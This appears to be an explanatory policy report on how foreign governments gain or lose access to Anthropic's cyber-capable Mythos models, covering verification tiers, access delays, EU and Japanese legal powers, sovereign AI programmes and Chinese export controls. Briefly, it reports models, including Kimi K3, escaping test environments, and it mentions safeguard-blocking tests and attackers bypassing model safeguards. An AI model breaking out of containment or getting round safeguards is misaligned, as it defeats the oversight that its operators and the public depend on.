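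The list of approved American institutions that the Commerce Department drew up in June grew into a broader "trusted partner" programme, which lets companies use the most advanced models before their public release. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after in corporate America and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. American companies could ask their own government for an explanation, but foreign agencies had no published criteria to meet and usually had to negotiate through their ministers.

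On 6 October Anthropic introduced a more predictable system. It merged Project Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on less capable models. The new programme included Mythos 5.1 in all three of its tiers and promised future models as well, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Mythos 5.2 joined in November. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

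| Tier | Permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision | Who reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days | Anthropic |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised attacks and attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer | Anthropic |
| Specialized Access | Also attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

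The tiers differ greatly in practice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each, with the safeguards set for different users. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

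Government security teams can apply for Defense Access, and government red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, can apply for the next tier. The published terms describe what an applicant must prove but don't list eligible countries. A government red team has to name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test. It also needs security measures such as background checks and devices the organisation controls. The conditions are demanding, but an agency can work out in advance whether it meets most of them.

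Washington still helps decide who gets the top tier. According to Help Net Security, this tier covers attack tests on interbank payment systems, telecom networks and government administrative networks. A foreign government that wants to use Mythos for such tests on its own ministries' networks must therefore accept an American review of its application. It would have to explain which systems it means to test and what it cannot do under Red Team Access, and some governments will forgo the top tier rather than accept that review.

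Another condition limits the standard approval to work on the user's own code and infrastructure. This may cause trouble for agencies like ENISA and CERT-In, which mostly help other organisations. An agency that checks a bank's software might need separate approval for a "managed service", in which the agency's staff run the model and give the bank only finished results. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week.

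Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Anthropic's planned system for storing that data with the customer would address part of CERT-In's concern, but the model would still process the agency's requests on servers outside India's control.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The terms don't guarantee a notice period, so a government that builds its security work around Mythos would need a plan for losing it. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces immediately lose their special access until the number of users falls back within the limit.

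Organisations already in Glasswing moved to the top tier and kept the models they were using without a new review. If ENISA got its access through Glasswing, as Anthropic proposed in its original invitation, it probably kept Mythos 5 on these terms, though it may still need approval for a newer version.

### How long foreign users waited

The delays below are measured from the day the first American organisations could use a model to the first day a foreign user is known to have had it. Most are upper limits, because agencies often start using a model before anyone reports it.

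| Foreign user and model | First American use | Known foreign use | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Japanese banks, Mythos Preview | 7 April | May | 24 to 54 days |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 June | 25 July | At most 46 days |
| ENISA, Mythos 5 | 9 June | 10 September | At most 93 days |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Never confirmed | Unknown |
| CERT-In, if it has Mythos 5 | 9 June | 4 November | At most 148 days |
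| UK AISI, model underlying Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Before release | None |
| Data Ingenious, Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 21 November | At most 12 days |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gives the starting date for Mythos 5. Counting from that date somewhat exaggerates the American advantage, because the June order led Anthropic to switch the model off for Americans too. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported on 27 June that Washington had let the company supply selected US firms again the day before. UK AISI waited at most 29 days from 26 June, and ENISA at most 76.

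CERT-In's wait is less certain. It would be up to 211 days if the agency has Mythos Preview, which American partners received in April, but only 64 days if it has Mythos 5.1. Whichever it has, Anthropic released a better version five days after The Indian Express reported the agency's access.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview and, 63 days later, Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 followed after 84 days, counting to the September release date given in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Mythos 5.2 came 69 days after Mythos 5.1. The gaps averaged 72 days. At that pace, a government that waited 46 days for each model would have the newest one for 26 days out of every 72, or about 36% of the time. A government that waited 93 days for each model would never have the newest one. It would be two versions behind for the first 21 days after each release and one version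 behind for the remaining 51.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, before ENISA is known to have used the model. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1 in its scans, Help Net Security reports. The gap between Mythos and Anthropic's more widely available models is smaller on at least one test. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 flaws that others had already published, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%, or about 150 fewer. Finding new flaws is probably a harder test. One security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found.

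## How recipient governments reduce their dependence

On 2 August 2026, while ENISA was still waiting for Mythos 5, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including by demanding access to models of this kind. Other governments have turned to national AI programmes, adopted open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), or tried to make the United States more dependent on them. Several of these efforts began before the June order.

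### Legal orders to developers

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from a developer. If these are insufficient, or a panel of scientists warns of a serious risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through an API, the connection that programs use to send requests to a model, or by other technical means, including source code. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the regulation setting out the procedure to 10 August. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the draft regulation included model weights and the infrastructure hosting the model among the things the Commission could demand.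 On paper, this is much more access than UK AISI gets through voluntary agreements.

In practice the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first binding requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

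On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were possible. By early December the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model.

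ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the new powers took effect, but through negotiations that had begun in the spring. The prospect of an Article 92 request may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, though there is no public evidence of this.

The Commission's power also does not cover some unreleased models, which is where Europe most needs it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer can therefore probably keep its newest model outside this power by not offering it in Europe. It is less clear how the definition applies to a model that only a few vetted European organisations use.

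The Commission's strongest sanctions are restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These may protect Europeans from a dangerous product, but they do not help a government gain access to a model either.

To use Article 92 well, the Commission also needs staff and secure computers. The AI Office is adding 38 staff to monitor companies, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments. In May, The Decoder observed that European regulators depended on companies to volunteer access. The law has since changed, but the Commission has not yet shown that it can test a frontier model against the developer's wishes.

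Japan is also considering penalties. Its AI law of May 2025 has none, because officials expected companies to cooperate without them. Kyoko Yoshinaga, who helped draft Japan's guidelines for businesses, explained in Transformer's *Japan’s unusual approach to AI policy* that Japanese companies often follow government instructions that are not legally binding. But in a draft of 27 November 2026, a government panel acknowledged that some AI providers did not cooperate with official inquiries, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026).

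Under the draft, the government would first recommend that a company make a correction. If the company ignored this without a good reason, the government would issue an order. It could punish the company only for disobeying the order or refusing to supply a report. The rules would apply to powerful services, including foreign ones, with enough users in Japan to pose a risk. The newspaper Nikkei reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the official text contains no figure. The government plans to submit a bill to parliament in 2027.

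Japan's ruling party had called for penalties in April, before the June order, mainly because of deepfakes and copyright infringement, according to CoinGeek's *Japan weighs strict AI rules as copyright fears mount*. Asia Today's *日자민, AI법 벌칙 검토…딥페이크·저작권 침해 대응 강화* reports that the party worried Japan would find it harder than the EU to get information from developers if only the EU could punish a refusal. That worry was sensible, but a fine of the size Nikkei reported would matter little to a large developer. The draft also concerns safeguards and information, so it would not entitle a Japanese ministry to use Mythos.

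### When Brussels orders what Washington forbids

If the European Commission ordered Anthropic to open a new model to European experts and the US Commerce Department forbade the company to give any foreigner access, Anthropic could not obey both. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, so a hypothetical developer with revenue of $40 billion could be fined up to $1.2 billion for refusing the Commission.

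Defying Washington would be worse for an American developer than defying a European order. In his June letter, Lutnick threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, and the company's managers and most of its staff live in the United States. The developer could escape a European order by leaving the European market, at a painful but bearable cost, whereas it could not realistically leave the United States. It would almost certainly obey Washington, as Anthropic did within hours on 12 June.

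A European order would be more useful against informal American pressure. If the White House made another request like the one in September, a company under a binding European order could reply that complying with the request would mean a large fine. Washington would then have to drop the request or issue a formal order, on legal grounds that were already doubtful in June. The Commission could also use Article 92 against a developer that was reluctant for its own reasons.

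Either use would be politically damaging, because large European fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump. In July an EU delegation visited the United States to plan a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier insisted that Europe's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

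### National AI programmes, old and new

Governments committed much of the money for their own AI before the June order. Canada promised C$2 billion for AI computing power in April 2024. In February 2025 the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private investment, including €20 billion for very large AI data centres. South Korea chose five teams to build national models in August 2025. The European Commission proposed its Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* describes four levels of protection for the cloud services that public bodies buy. The strictest level requires full EU ownership and keeps all data inside the EU.

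Plans for Lumen Sovereign, billed as Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model, became public at about the same time as the order. The British AI company Cosine is designing the model with BAE Systems, BT and several banks. A group like that takes months to assemble, so the order is very unlikely to have caused the project. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks puts the government funding at £500 million and says Cosine will train the model entirely on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer.

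Isambard-AI has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. At 40% of peak speed, the whole machine would need about 18 months to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold above which the abandoned Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. Lumen is therefore unlikely to match the leading American models unless its builders start from an existing open model. It could still be useful to a bank or a defence company that wants to run a model on its own premises.

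The Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence, published on 7 July, is closer to a response to the cut-off. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the Commission concedes in the plan that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the EU and that their availability often depends on opaque processes. The German Marshall Fund notes that the plan aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create structured ways to get secure access to them. Less than a month after the June order, the Commission was seeking better access to foreign models as well as more capacity at home.

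Some agencies have replaced American software, though not frontier models. In June France's domestic intelligence service announced that it was dropping the American company Palantir for ChapsVision, a French firm, and its German counterpart has made a similar change. Agencies usually spend a long time preparing such a move, so the June order probably had little influence on these decisions. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to keep moving its most sensitive security data to European systems while businesses continue to use American ones.

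*The Moonshot*, which Leicht wrote on the weekend of the shutdown, argues that if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and Washington is too erratic to rely on, a country that wants sovereignty has to compete at the frontier. He calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". He says he has questioned both premises himself, but he thinks the evidence for them is growing. He still prefers access agreements and mutual dependence where they can work.

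On those premises, the present programmes are far too small. The EU's €20 billion for large data centres is about 5% of the $500 billion that Leicht's interviewee estimated a rival frontier developer would need. But most government uses of AI don't require the best model. A tax office that uses a model to sort letters needs one that will still be available next year, and a modest European or Canadian model could do that job.

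The German Marshall Fund points to the steady growth of Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known AI developer, while a column in Business Standard judges that Mistral has lost a great deal of ground to the leaders. Both can be true, because a company can win customers who want a European supplier and still fall further behind the frontier.

### What the open-weight lag means for defenders

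Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released, but its value as a fallback depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the general lag at about three months on average. UK AISI's more recent comparison put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about two or three new versions of Mythos in that time.

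The lag also gives defenders a limited time to repair their software, because criminals can download open models too. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, in October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain flaw on the day of its release, and open models can find it 120 to 210 days later. A government with the closed model on the first day has that long to repair the flaw before every criminal group can look for it, and a government that gets access later has less time.

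| Wait for the closed model | Repair time before open models catch up |
| --- | --- |
| None, like the first American users | 120 to 210 days |
| 46 days, the longest UK AISI can have waited for Mythos 5 | 74 to 164 days |
| 93 days, the longest ENISA can have waited | 27 to 117 days |
| 148 days, the longest CERT-In can have waited if it has Mythos 5 | At most 62 days, possibly none |
| No access, open models only | None |

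These figures combine different cyber abilities. Kimi K3 trailed much further behind on the hardest exploits than on ordinary network attacks, so the most dangerous flaws may stay hidden for longer. But attackers who steal access to a closed model or bypass its safeguards do not need to wait for an open one.

An agency that has only open models can still scan its systems with the same tools most criminals have, which is much better than not scanning them. It also keeps its code on its own machines, which would remove CERT-In's main objection to Mythos. But it would have to isolate the model carefully. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment, although it did not try to attack anyone else's website.

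### Chinese models and Beijing's own export controls

Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, and Beijing has begun to treat such technology as a strategic asset. Reuters reported in early July that officials from China's Ministry of Commerce had spent about a month consulting Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about restricting foreign access to the country's best models (Mint, *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*). The Financial Times reported later that month that the talks had covered limits on letting foreign users download model weights (The Business Times, *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, 2026).

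On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked among the world's top ten in certain abilities. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, under which the 2-trillion-parameter threshold would apply only to models trained on sensitive Chinese data. Two law firms that examined the draft treat model size and the use of sensitive data as separate tests, which is probably the better reading.

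The draft would leave much of what foreign governments use today unrestricted. Already published weights would be exempt, and so would the use of Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Installing one of the restricted models on servers abroad would require a licence, although the ministry promises automatic approval in some cases. This is nearly the opposite of the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from using hosted models. Governments could keep using Chinese models online, but they would have to send their requests to a Chinese company.

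A separate item on the list would hurt defenders more. Companies would need a licence to export AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities that met certain benchmarks, and could not export the most capable tools for writing malicious code against critical infrastructure at all. The ministry justified the controls by citing the risk that hostile groups would misuse the technology, an argument very similar to the American one about Mythos.

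China's expanded export controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Only a registration duty is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any listed technology, including when they license model weights to a foreign user, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The ministry learns from registration what is leaving the country, but registration is not a licence.

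Chinese developers have been more cautious since then. By mid-November, Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding and Anderson link these changes to the government's proposal, though Alibaba may also have wanted to charge for a model it would once have given away. These changes currently matter more to a foreign agency than the draft does. The agency can keep its old copy of Qwen, but it is not entitled to the next one, and models without offensive skills are less useful for its security work.

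Using Chinese models may also cause trouble with Washington. In July the United States threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies, and accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build Kimi K3. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that distillation is common in both countries. An American ally that built a public service on Kimi could find its supplier under American sanctions.

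### Becoming useful to the supplier

Britain's testing institute has done more to secure access to frontier AI than any law or national model so far, although its expertise did not get it access to Mythos 5.1. The EU's planned test environments may earn it similar goodwill from developers if the AI Office can convince them that it will keep their secrets even though it also regulates them.

Offering sites and investment has worked for the United Arab Emirates, at least with chips. On 1 July Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should help design controls. Later that month his country received looser chip rules, but they did not cover access to Mythos.

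Joining American supply-chain agreements has brought governments even less model access. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, but ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5 until September.

The German Marshall Fund sees more potential in allies' existing role in producing advanced chips. It argues that no export control system for frontier AI will work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are all important to that production. These countries therefore have a good claim to help write the rules. They have not made chip supplies conditional on access to models, and threatening to do so would endanger their own industries. The Fund suggests a transatlantic working group that could settle disputes over AI export controls before they lead to another cut-off.

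### Allies complain and keep applying

Two days after the June order, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said, "It is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that his government had received access to Mythos earlier that month. Gartner, a research firm, warned its clients that a government would probably block a model again. Many American security experts feared that American policy was pushing allies towards other suppliers, and that fear was therefore reasonable.

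Governments have nevertheless kept asking for American models. On 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned, Regnier said the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic about Mythos. He added that the EU already had GPT-5.5-Cyber. Its fallback was therefore another American product. Private users made similar choices. Thoughtworks describes a team that depended almost entirely on Fable 5 for programming and switched to OpenAI's Codex within hours.

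Leicht told Axios that no other country, including China, is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration hesitate. He also thought Chinese open models would be an attractive backup for some uses. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to governments, expected them to work with American companies where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in this view, but it fits what Europe and Canada are doing.

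A government that had lost all confidence in Washington would still apply for access to Mythos if nothing else could find the same flaws, so the queue for the model does not show that governments trust the supplier. A loss of trust would show first in purchases of systems that have good substitutes, such as those for document search, translation and the analysis of secret files. Governments replace these systems over several years, so the contracts up for renewal in 2027 and 2028 will be better evidence of whether trust has fallen than anything governments said or signed in the six months after the order.
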